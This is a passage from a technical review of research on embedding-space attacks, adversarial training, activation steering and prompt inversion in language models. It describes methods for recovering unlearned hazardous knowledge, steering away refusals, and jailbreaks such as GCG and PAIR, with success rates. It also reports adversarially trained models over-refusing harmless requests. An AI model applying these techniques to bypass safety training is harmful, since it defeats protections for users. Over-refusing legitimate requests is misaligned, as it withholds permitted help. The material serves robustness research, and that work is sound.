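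The attack's score nearly matches the original model's, but the comparison is uneven. The original model answered each question once, while the attack got credit for any correct answer over 100 steps, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. Sampling 100 answers per question from the unlearned model, without the attack, found a correct answer to 27.8% of the questions. Ordinary text generation could therefore recover most of the knowledge that the attack recovered. The attack mainly raised the share of answers that were correct, from 3.6% with sampling to 9.7%.

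The results also suggest that the answers came from the weights. Vectors shared across all the questions recovered more than vectors trained for each question, and one vector recovered at least as much as twenty. If the vectors had been supplying the answers, more capacity per question should have helped.

The TOFU results are harder to interpret. The attack raised the word overlap between the unlearned model's answers and the correct answers from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. But Schwinn and colleagues did not run the attack on a model that had never seen the facts, so some of the increase may come from fuller answers that happen to share more words with the correct ones.

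The jailbreaks don't have the same weakness. A compliant opening restates the request without any of the harmful detail, and a vector trained on 130 requests can't have stored the answers to 390 others. So the behaviour was still in the weights, hidden by the refusals.

### Is there a prompt that would do the same?

An attacker with the model's weights has options besides optimizing free embedding vectors, such as fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of making Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology. Within 16 steps of fine-tuning, they could undo every method that had left the model generally useful.

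An embedding-space attack can't establish whether a model behind a chat window is safe. If the attack succeeds, there may still be no string of real tokens that would. The attack can choose any vectors, including the embeddings of real tokens, so if even the best vectors failed, every string of the same length in the same position would fail too. But the optimiser may have missed the best vectors, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe.

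Embedding-space attacks can still help compare models. Che and colleagues attacked 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B with free vectors and with five kinds of text attack. They trained each attack to work on any question, so it could not just supply the answers. Versions that were weaker against free vectors also tended to be weaker against the best text attack. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because 64 of the 65 versions are snapshots from only eight training runs. The relationship was weaker for a separate text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. In a similar test of jailbreaks on nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation.

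A model can also resist text attacks while remaining vulnerable to attacks on its internals or weights. The unlearning method with the best balance of forgetting and usefulness reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best text attack raised it to only 28%, while the best attack on the model's internals or weights raised it to 66%. The knowledge was still in the model, but none of the text attacks recovered much of it. A better text attack might, but the 66% result doesn't show whether one exists.

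### Training against small perturbations

Developers can use embedding-space attacks to make a model more robust. In *adversarial training*, they search for a change to the input that makes a harmful answer likely, then update the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. They have to repeat the search after each update because the most damaging change depends on the current weights. Doing this with a discrete attack such as GCG takes a great deal of compute.

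Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, searched in embedding space instead. Unlike the attack above, theirs added no new positions and had a strict size limit. For a request x with n tokens, the allowed perturbations were

T(x) = {(δ₁, …, δₙ) : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i}.

Xhonneux and colleagues let each token's embedding move anywhere inside a ball of radius ε, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Finding one perturbation took a total of 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 in R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG strings. They estimate that their whole training run needed 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

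A ball this small will rarely contain the embedding of any other token, so the training perturbations almost never correspond to a different text. Any protection against text attacks has to come from generalisation, and Xhonneux and colleagues did find some protection. They tested 40 harmful requests with GCG and two other text attacks, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after continuous training, compared with 40% after R2D2. A variant of continuous training that penalises drift from the model's original behaviour stopped all three attacks on Phi-3 mini. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not make Gemma more robust, so the perturbations do seem to matter.

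The protection was uneven, as PAIR still often succeeded against Mistral 7B, and against Phi-3 mini without the variant. Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that their models judged requests partly by grammar. The models refused even harmless commands phrased like the training examples, but often accepted the same requests, including harmful ones, when they were phrased as polite questions.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between loss under continuous attack and loss under GCG across versions of Gemma, and suggest that the continuous loss could stand in for the GCG loss. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this strong would produce with only four models. All four were versions of one model, and GCG is the text attack most like the continuous one, so the correlation is weak evidence about paraphrases.

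### Do small perturbations cover the text attacks?

*MIXAT* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing four kinds of adversarial training. Continuous training perturbs the embeddings of the plain request, as Xhonneux and colleagues did. Discrete training uses real text, here paraphrases that apply a persuasion technique to the request. Alternating training switches between these two kinds of example. Mixed training, which *MIXAT* proposes, paraphrases the request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x and B is the small ball, alternating training covers R(x) together with x + B, while mixed training covers R(x) + B, a ball around every paraphrase. By default, half of the mixed training batches still use the plain request.

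The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr 7B, in percent. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of seven attacks worked, including asking directly.

| Training | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Continuous | 25 | 55 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Discrete | 2.5 | 15 | 55 | 77.5 |
| Alternating | 2.5 | 15 | 10 | 22.5 |
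| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15 |

Continuous training helped most against GCG and much less against rewritten requests, while discrete training did the reverse. On larger models, each was weak on its own. With Qwen2.5 32B, at least one attack worked on 82.5% of requests after continuous training and on 100% after discrete training. Mixed training reduced the rate to 7.5%. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 82.5% for continuous, 70% for discrete, 37.5% for alternating and 25% for mixed training.

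These numbers are noisy because there were only 40 requests, so each is worth 2.5 points. Three rounds of attacks on the same continuously trained Zephyr gave overall rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, while a model with mixed training stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%. The advantage of mixed over continuous training is too large to be noise. Mixed training's lead over alternating training on Zephyr is only three requests, but it also did better at eight of the nine proportions of paraphrases that *MIXAT* tested.

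Small perturbations of the plain request don't cover the space of text attacks. A persuasive paraphrase may be several times as long as the original and share few words with it, so small changes to each embedding can't turn one into the other. Paraphrasing the request first starts the gradient search in a region where real attacks occur, and the search then finds the most damaging point nearby. Using paraphrases in just 10% of the training batches cut the overall attack success rate on Zephyr from 75% to 22.5%.

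Training on the paraphrases doesn't protect against every attack either, since GCG still worked on 12.5% of requests. Adding some GCG strings to the training data reduced that to 2.5% on Zephyr, but increased training time from two hours to 16.

*MIXAT* also tries to measure coverage directly by comparing how similar different versions of a request are. Perturbed paraphrases were the least similar to the original, which fits the idea that they cover a wider range of inputs, but the comparison includes only six versions of one request. In another of its examples, perturbing a paraphrase that had worked made the model repeat a few words endlessly, so some of the additional inputs are useless to an attacker.

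Some of the robustness comes from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch models that refuse too readily. Llama 3 8B complied with 98% of them before training, 40% after mixed training, 48.4% after continuous training, and 84.4% after discrete training.

Perturbing the plain requests may be the cause, because it could teach a model to refuse anything phrased like them, as Xhonneux and colleagues saw. In one run on Zephyr, *MIXAT* perturbed only paraphrases of the requests. The model still complied with 93.6% of the harmless requests, and the overall attack success rate was 12.5%. That result needs repeating, because compliance varied by as much as 26 percentage points between otherwise identical runs of mixed training.

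## Why does strong steering make a model incoherent?

Steering often makes a model's replies incoherent, whereas embedding-space attacks usually leave them fluent. Steering adds the same vector v, multiplied by a steering factor m, to the activation h at every position, whatever the model is writing. A small m does little harm, but a large one makes the model invent facts, repeat itself or produce strings of unrelated words.

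The usual explanation is that strong steering moves the activation off the manifold, where the later layers can't process it reliably. Xu and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula, which makes it easier to see what the evidence supports.

### Preference and utility

To measure the wanted effect and the damage on one scale, Xu and colleagues take a prompt q and two matched answers. A₊ expresses the concept and A₋ expresses its opposite, like a glowing and a scathing review of the same restaurant. The *preference log-odds* compare the probabilities of the two answers:

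log [P(A₊ | q) / P(A₋ | q)].

The *utility log-odds* compare the total probability of both answers, U = P(A₊ | q) + P(A₋ | q), with the probability of everything else the model might write:

log [U / (1 − U)].

Suppose an unsteered model gives the glowing review a probability of 0.3 and the scathing one 0.1. (Real answers contain many tokens, so their probabilities are far smaller.) Preference is log 3 ≈ 1.1, and utility is log (0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4. Steering changes the two probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01. Preference rises to log 9 ≈ 2.2, but utility falls to log (0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. The steered model is nine times as likely to write the glowing review as the scathing one, but it writes neither 90% of the time.

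"Something else" includes both gibberish and any good review worded differently, so utility in this sense is only a proxy for coherence. Steering that changed only the model's phrasing would lower it too.

Xu and colleagues tracked preference and utility in the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used a personality test, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They also tried two ways of editing the model's weights, scaling each edit by m in the same way. All the curves had similar shapes. Preference rose in a straight line at first as m grew, then flattened. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell on both sides before levelling off.

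Behaviour can change abruptly even when log-odds change linearly. As the log-odds rise from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the probability rises from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, with most of the change in the middle. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that the effects of prompt examples and steering add together in log-odds. A slight change to either can therefore shift behaviour suddenly when the probability is near 50%.

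### A formula for the damage

Xu and colleagues describe the damage with a validity function D, which is 1 when the later layers can decode the activation fully and falls towards 0 as it moves away from the manifold. For pushes in the positive direction,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p).

Steering moves the activation along a straight line, and m₊ is the point where this line crosses the manifold. L sets how far the activation can go past that point before validity drops much. L is large if the line runs nearly along the manifold and small if it cuts straight across. The exponent p sets how quickly validity falls after that. Steering in the negative direction has separate values for all three parameters.

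The utility log-odds are then a constant times D(m), plus an offset. The preference log-odds have an extra term that grows with m:

(αm + β) · D(m) + b.

Here α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the model's own direction for the concept, and β and b are constants. The table uses m₊ = 1, L = 4, p = 1 and α = 1, and leaves out β and b.

| Steering factor m | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
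|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity D(m) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Preference m·D(m) | 0 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.53 |

The effect on preference peaks at m = √5, about 2.2, and then falls. At m = 5 the effect is no stronger than at m = 1, but validity is only a fifth as high. Anyone who keeps raising m to strengthen weak steering will eventually lose both the concept and the coherence.

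In this example, validity is also higher at m = 1 than with no steering. Xu and colleagues likewise sometimes found that weak steering raised utility.

The formula fits the measurements well. R², the share of a curve's variation that a formula explains, was above 0.95 in most settings for preference and usually above 0.97 for utility. For difference-of-means steering, it averaged 0.97 to 0.98 on both models. When Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to separate test data, some fits were weaker, including an R² of 0.70 for a weight edit on the personality test.

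But this doesn't show that a manifold exists. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, including the separate values for negative pushes, and the curves it is fitted to are smooth, with few features. The term m·D(m) keeps rising with m if p is below ½, levels off if p = ½ and collapses if p is above ½. Xu and colleagues assume the manifold and never measure the distance to it. They also give preference and utility separate decay functions, although both are supposed to depend on the same distance. A harder test would be to fit D to the utility curve and then use it to predict where preference peaks.

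A much simpler process produces the same formula. Models like these rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. Suppose h and v both have length 1 and are at right angles. After rescaling, the steered activation is

(h + mv) / √(1 + m²).

The remaining amount of the original activation is 1/√(1 + m²), which equals D(m) with m₊ = 0, L = 1 and p = ½. The amount of the steering vector is m·D(m), which rises linearly at first and then flattens. If h and v aren't at right angles, D has the same form apart from a constant factor, but its peak moves away from zero.

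So rescaling could explain both curves without any manifold, because a large mv crowds out the information in h. The original activation shrinks to 32% of its size at m = 3 and to 11% at m = 9. The resulting activation is probably off-distribution too, so both explanations could be true, and the good fit isn't evidence for one over the other.

### What goes wrong in real text

The log-odds only describe how likely a model is to give prepared answers. To see what steered models actually write, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, had 13 models summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Steering pushed the summaries towards or away from a topic, positive sentiment, simple language or toxicity, with factors of up to 5 in either direction.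 (These factors aren't comparable with the values of m in the example, because the size of the push also depends on the length of v.)

Braun and colleagues used steering to control the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries, but above a steering factor of 2 every model's summaries got much worse. The models first made up facts that fit the steering direction, especially when steered for sentiment. Steering for simpler or more complex language led to fewer made-up facts, perhaps because a model can change its style without changing the content. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction.

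The topic scores rose as the steering factor increased to 2, but they had fallen by the time it reached 5, when the text was breaking down. This matches the rise and fall of m·D(m).

Toxicity was the hardest property to produce. Llama 8B wrote almost nothing toxic until the steering factor reached 2, but the quality of its summaries dropped sharply once the factor passed 1. Braun and colleagues suspect that getting past the model's safety training required pushing the model out of distribution. At high strengths, the output often turned into loops of toxic keywords.

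The larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at steering strengths that badly damaged the smaller models' output. Adding a suitable prompt also reduced the strength needed. Gemma 12B reached the same shift in sentiment at a steering factor of about 0.5 with a prompt and 1.5 without one.

The loops make sense if the steering vector outweighs the original activation, h. The same vector is added at every position, so as h becomes smaller relative to it, the activations at different positions become more alike and the model keeps predicting the same few words. Each repeated word then becomes part of the context, which makes another repetition more likely.

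The invented facts are harder to explain by distance from natural activations. A cheerful summary with made-up good news can be fluent, and its activations may be typical of a summary of a happier article. They are wrong only for the article the model was given. Comparing them with natural activations from all kinds of text can miss this error, and so can measuring perplexity.

### Moving the activation back

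If leaving the distribution makes a model incoherent, moving the steered activation back into it should restore coherence without removing the concept. Luo and colleagues tried this with the Generative Latent Prior, their generator of artificial activations. Their experiment is the closest thing to a causal test of the manifold explanation.

The generator is a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. Luo and colleagues trained it on one billion activations from a middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. During training, they mixed each activation z with random noise ε,

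(1 − t)z + tε,

where t is between 0 and 1, and the network learned to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following this direction backwards in small steps turns pure noise into a plausible activation.

Correcting a steered activation uses only the second half of that journey:

1. Add the steering vector as usual.
2. Mix the result with an equal amount of random noise (t = 0.5), after putting both on the same scale.
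3. Remove the noise in 20 small steps, using the network's predictions.

The noise hides small irregularities, but a steering vector about as long as the activation is large enough to remain. The network then fills in the lost detail with what natural activations usually contain. More noise lets the network repair more of the activation, but also destroys more of the original information.

The procedure itself does little damage. When Luo and colleagues applied it to unsteered activations in Llama 8B, the model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.05. Replacing the activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.20.

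They then steered Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder, and a judge model scored the text for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept. At the same concept strength, the corrected outputs were more fluent. The correction also worked for three personality traits in the chat version of the model, even though the generator was trained only on activations from the base version.

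The improvement has limits. In one comparison for an "evil" persona, the correction let Luo and colleagues raise the steering strength from 2 to 3 with the same fluency score. But that score was 34 out of 100, so the text was poor in both cases.

The strongest support for the manifold explanation comes from comparing generators of different quality. On Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues trained generators with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and used each one to correct steering for positive sentiment. Generators that had learned the distribution of activations better produced higher combined scores for sentiment and fluency. If the correction helped only by adding noise or weakening the steering, we would have little reason to expect its benefit to increase with the generator's quality. The correction also helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, where the manifold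 explanation predicts the most damage.

Correcting the activation still isn't a clean causal test, because it may change the activation's length and unrelated features as well as its distance from natural activations. The generator handles each position separately, without information about the surrounding text, so it can produce an activation that is natural for some text but wrong for this one.

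In one example, Luo and colleagues prompted Llama 8B to solve a cubic equation while steering it towards proper nouns and dates. Without the correction, the model produced a long list of lettered number pairs. With it, the model wrote a story about a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983. The second output is more readable and matches the concept better, but neither solves the equation. Returning to the distribution appears to restore fluency more reliably than task performance.

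### Why the direction of the push matters

Perturbations of equal length have very different effects, so distance alone can't explain the damage. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They chose a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as the negative log-probability of that token under steering. They then estimated how strongly this loss curves as the steering vector changes in different directions.

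The curvature in the sharpest direction was 50 to 3,727 times that in the flattest direction found, depending on the model, layer and behaviour. Sharp directions are risky because the later layers turn a small change along them into a large change in the output, and the result varies from one input to another.

The 15 sharpest directions held only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length, but they can still account for most of its effect. Suppose they hold 2.6% of the squared length, and the curvature is 100 along them and 1 in every other direction. They then contribute 0.026 × 100 = 2.6 to the vector's overall curvature, and the other directions contribute 0.974 × 1 ≈ 1. Removing those 15 components would cut the curvature by nearly three quarters but barely change the vector's direction (the cosine between the old and new vectors would be √0.974 ≈ 0.99).

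Azizi and colleagues removed this part from real steering vectors and compared the two versions in 25 settings, with 50 replies in each. The cleaned vector did better every time. A vector meant to make Qwen refuse more harmful requests had lowered its refusal rate from 78% to as little as 36%. The cleaned version raised it to between 88% and 98%.

Steering can work on some inputs and backfire on others. Braun's thesis instead attributes this to the lack of a single straight direction that describes the behaviour well. The refusal result suggests that a vector can also combine a usable direction with a small part that spoils it.

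Most of these tests scored behaviour rather than coherence, but there is some evidence on coherence. In the refusal tests, steering only along the sharp directions at a strength of 5 made 70% to 100% of replies mostly incoherent. On Llama, removing those directions also made the difference between steered and unsteered next-token probabilities three to four times smaller.

Curvature could explain why leaving the distribution makes a model incoherent. Later layers may be especially sensitive in directions where natural activations hardly vary, since training included few examples of such variation. Azizi and colleagues compared the sharp directions with the 15 directions in which activations vary most, and found no more overlap than between random directions. But an activation in these models has about 4,000 dimensions, so this doesn't show whether activations vary unusually little in the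 sharp directions. They also estimated the curvature from 12 prompts at a steering strength of 1, while the refusal results came from much stronger steering.

### The length of the activation

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Some methods instead rotate the activation towards the concept and keep its length constant, which should keep the result closer to the activations the model normally produces. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested whether this helps in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

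Simple classifiers could recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity almost as well from an activation's direction alone as from the full activation. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. The direction therefore contains nearly all the information about these concepts, but the length could still affect whether the model works properly.

The table compares three ways of giving an activation a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction. Each starts from an activation of length 1 perpendicular to that direction.

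| Method | Concept part | Everything else | Total length | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate at constant length | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Rotate, then lengthen by 20% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Add the concept vector | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at high strengths, rotating an activation at constant length raised perplexity far more than adding the steering vector, even though adding moves the activation farther. Lengthening the rotated activation by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the concept scores by no more than 2.5 percentage points. All three activations point in the same direction. They measured perplexity on fixed passages from Wikipedia, so repetitive output couldn't lower it.

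This is hard to explain if we measure damage by distance from the original activation. It also shows that keeping the activation's length natural doesn't guarantee that the model will process it well.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information unrelated to the concept. But the ratio between the concept and everything else is the same in all three rows, and the next layer rescales its input, so the rescaled input should be nearly the same each time. The difference may come from the updates that the layers then add. An update of a given size changes a long activation less than a short one, so bad updates that the layers compute from a distorted input would do less damage to a longer activation. No one has tested either explanation directly yet.

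Restoring each activation's original length made very little difference when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same amount at every position. It had a large effect only when they adjusted the amount at each position to reach the same angle. They steered at one layer per model, about three quarters of the way through, so the effect may differ at other layers.

### Effects on unrelated features

A vector meant to make a model cheerful may also make it informal or careless with numbers, because directions for different features overlap. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the features that nobody meant to alter. If steering moves an activation from h to x, the damage is

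(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

The matrix Σ determines how much a change in each direction counts. Listing every feature in a model is impossible, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from natural activations. As a result, directions in which those activations are usually large count the most.

Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of a similar matrix, so it ranks directions in nearly the opposite order. Suppose natural activations have a mean of zero, with a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A step of length 1 in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 and a collateral damage of 4. In the second direction, the distance is 2 and the damage is 0.25. The high-variance step stays within the distribution but disturbs features the model uses a lot, while the low-variance step disturbs few known features but quickly leaves the distribution.

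Both kinds of damage could be real, but the evidence for this one is limited. On Qwen 2.5 14B, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But the data points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering both lowers accuracy and increases almost any measure of how far the activation has moved. Other measures might therefore correlate just as well.

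A better test is whether avoiding collateral damage helps. Nguyen and colleagues built a method that rotates the activation to a chosen angle with as little collateral damage as possible, and compared it with plain rotation, which treats all directions alike. They steered four models away from refusing harmful requests. The new method's average jailbreak success rate differed from plain rotation's by −0.7 to +2.1 percentage points, and its benchmark accuracy by −0.3 to +0.3 points. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so differences this small could be noise. Accounting for which directions the model uses most added little to plain rotation.

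Both rotation methods preserved accuracy better than simple addition. On Gemma 2 9B, addition lowered accuracy by 10% to 20% when it got past 30% to 40% of refusals. Aparin and Gaintseva found that addition did less damage than rotation, but they adjusted the amount added at each position to reach the same angle. Simple addition uses one amount everywhere, which can be too much for a short activation and too little for a long one.

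### Damage across a conversation

An amount of steering that is acceptable at first can become too much in a long conversation. At every layer, the model stores two vectors for each earlier position, called keys and values, and uses them to process new tokens without recomputing the whole conversation. Steering changes the activations, which changes the keys and values computed from them in later layers. Each new token is then affected both by the steering applied to it directly and by the stored keys and values of earlier steered tokens.

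In *Prompt-Activation Duality*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this KV-cache contamination and argue that it turns a local change into damage that accumulates over the conversation. Like Heyman and Vandeputte's method, their alternative derives its steering signal from prompts, specifically from what a system prompt adds to the model's attention.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports results from 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, using five concepts and keeping the cache from one turn to the next. The steering strengths were chosen to work well on the first turn. With difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71% because the model gradually drifted from the instruction, though its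 replies stayed fluent.

The prompted model also declined, even with no steered activations in its cache, but it lost only about a fifth of its initial success rate, while the steered model lost nearly three quarters. The repetition could also spread through the text. Once a reply contains a loop, it stays in the context on every later turn, and the model may continue it. Recomputing the cache without steering after each turn, while keeping the same text, would separate the effect of the cached activations from that of the repeated text.

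The build-up doesn't always happen. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B over several turns. In a test involving dismissive behaviour, the method that pushed activations the farthest raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply from about 4% to 18% by turn nine. One of the gentler methods caused no increase. In a similar test involving dishonesty, repetition stayed below 5% with all three methods, even though the strongest one pushed the activations just as persistently.

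## Can any prompt reproduce the states that steering creates?

Steering that is too weak to damage a model's text may still put the model in a state that no prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues proved a version of this claim in 2026. The result matters for red teaming because researchers often assume that a user could prompt the model into a behaviour they produced by steering.

### Why different prompts give different activations

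The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025), which proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token.

Their argument treats each activation as a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. The difference between two such functions is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. In the second case, weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in that set.

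If a model has a single weight θ, and prompt A gives the activation θ while prompt B gives θ², the two activations are equal only if θ is 0 or 1. Training starts from random weights, so the probability of either value is zero. In a real model, the weights for which any given pair of prompts produces the same activation also form a set of measure zero. The model accepts finitely many prompts, so the combined set for all pairs has measure zero too. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that a finite number of training steps almost surely doesn't move the weights into this set. "Almost surely" refers to the random starting weights, and the result covers every pair of prompts at once.

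### Three kinds of steering vector

Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to the distance between a steered activation and a natural one. Steering only adds a vector, so the squared distance is still real-analytic in the weights. They then need only one setting of the weights at which the two activations differ.

A random steering vector v almost surely creates a state that no prompt can reproduce. In the one-weight model, steering prompt A gives θ + v, which equals θ² only when v = θ² − θ, and a random v has probability zero of taking that value.

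A difference-of-means vector comes from the model's own activations, so it isn't random. Some choices of contrasting prompts would guarantee that a prompt reproduces the steered state. For example, if one set contained only B and the other only A, then v would be θ² − θ, and steering A would give θ² whatever the weight. Mishra and colleagues rule this out by requiring at least two prompts in each set. They also assume that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in all of them.

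Chat prompts usually violate that last assumption, since they all begin with the same marker. The theorem probably still holds, because the assumption is meant to rule out a much more specific coincidence, such as every prompt in one set ending in one particular token and every prompt in the other set ending in a different one. If both sets end in the same token, its contribution to v cancels out.

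Finally, someone could force a match by setting v to the exact difference between two prompts' activations. But steering adds the same v at the next position, where the two runs almost surely differ by a different vector, so the match ends after one token. Someone who chose a new vector at every position could maintain the match by copying in the other prompt's activations, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of edit.

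It doesn't cover free embeddings either, because the proof depends on prompts being discrete. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies whether networks with continuous inputs are *surjective*, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the paper finds that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective.

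### Searching for a matching prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also devised SipIt, a method for recovering a prompt from its activations. The activation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. SipIt therefore tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and repeats the process for each later position. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 2.6 million trials, compared with about 10^102 possible prompts. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

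Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used ten harmful requests with steering that removes refusals, and ten ordinary questions with steering towards an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations on all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations.

They then made the search accept the nearest token at each position, even though it didn't match. This usually rebuilt the original prompt, sometimes with a wrong token or two, and the model answered the rebuilt prompt as it would without steering. Stronger steering didn't bring other tokens any closer.

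The original token's activation normally stays the nearest even after a long push, because another token's activation is closer only if it lies in roughly the direction of the steering vector. Suppose the other activation is 10 units from the original and the steering vector is 20 units long. The other activation is then nearer to the steered one only if the cosine between the two directions is above 10 / (2 × 20) = 0.25. Random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Llama 3.2 1B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

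SipIt covers only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, Mishra and colleagues used *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They put up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. On Llama 3.2 1B, 32 to 64 examples often stopped the model from refusing, as steering does. But the activations on the test request and its answer were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved farther away as the number of examples grew. On the other models, the distance rose only slightly or stayed flat.

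Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples get past refusals by a different mechanism than steering does. The distances alone can't establish this, because 64 examples also change an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves an activation 5 units along a refusal direction, and the examples move it the same 5 units plus 12 units in an unrelated direction. The examples then reproduce the whole effect on refusal, even though the distance to the steered activation grows from 5 to 12. Measuring the movement along the refusal direction, or repeating the test with harmless examples, would help distinguish a different mechanism from unrelated changes.

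An automatic prompt optimiser ended up with a prompt that told the model to repeat the steered answer, but the model refused. In another test, Llama 3.2 1B copied a steered answer word for word when prompted to, but its activations didn't match the steered ones.

### How close is close enough?

We learn little from finding that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, the two closest last-token activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B were 0.129 apart. Moving one of them by 0.001 would almost surely give an activation that no prompt produces, but the model would probably write the same reply. Processing several prompts in one batch can also shift activations slightly, so Mishra and colleagues accepted a match when one token was about ten times closer than the next closest.

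The theorem also assumes unlimited precision. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B holds at most 65,536 bits. There are more than 2^65,536 possible 3,900-token prompts, so some of them must share the same last-token activation. Such pairs seem very hard to find by chance. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact matches in large sets of prompts on Llama 3 and Qwen models, either in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of matches. Mishra and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover rounding, but they got similar results on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B.

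The inversion experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem in one respect, because the steered activations were far from those of every candidate token, not just unequal to them. Mishra and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether some longer or differently worded prompt comes close.

Heyman and Vandeputte provide a useful yardstick for closeness. They recorded how a prompt asking for a trait changes a model's activations, then measured how far other methods were from making the same change:

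‖Δ_prompt − Δ_method‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖.

A score of 0 means that steering changes the activations exactly as the prompt does, and 1 means that the steered activations are no closer to the prompted ones than those of an unsteered run. On Llama 3.2 3B, with prompts asking for flattery, ordinary steering at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it left the activations farther from the prompted state than no steering would. The score fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that those layers partly correct the mismatch.

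Two prompts that ask for the same trait in different words don't produce identical activations. From layer 10 onwards, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method came closer to the original prompt's activations than the reworded prompts did. Steered activations can therefore be as close to prompted ones as can reasonably be expected, although this method had a known prompt to imitate and most steering vectors have no such prompt.

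An activation's effect may depend on the region it falls in, not on its exact position. Finlayson and colleagues moved activations along circles, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. Natural activations lay in separate *basins*, where the output changes slowly, and the output changed faster between basins. In Llama 3 8B, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins. Pushing only the activation of a reply's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless question, and the activations of the following tokens landed in that basin without further steering.

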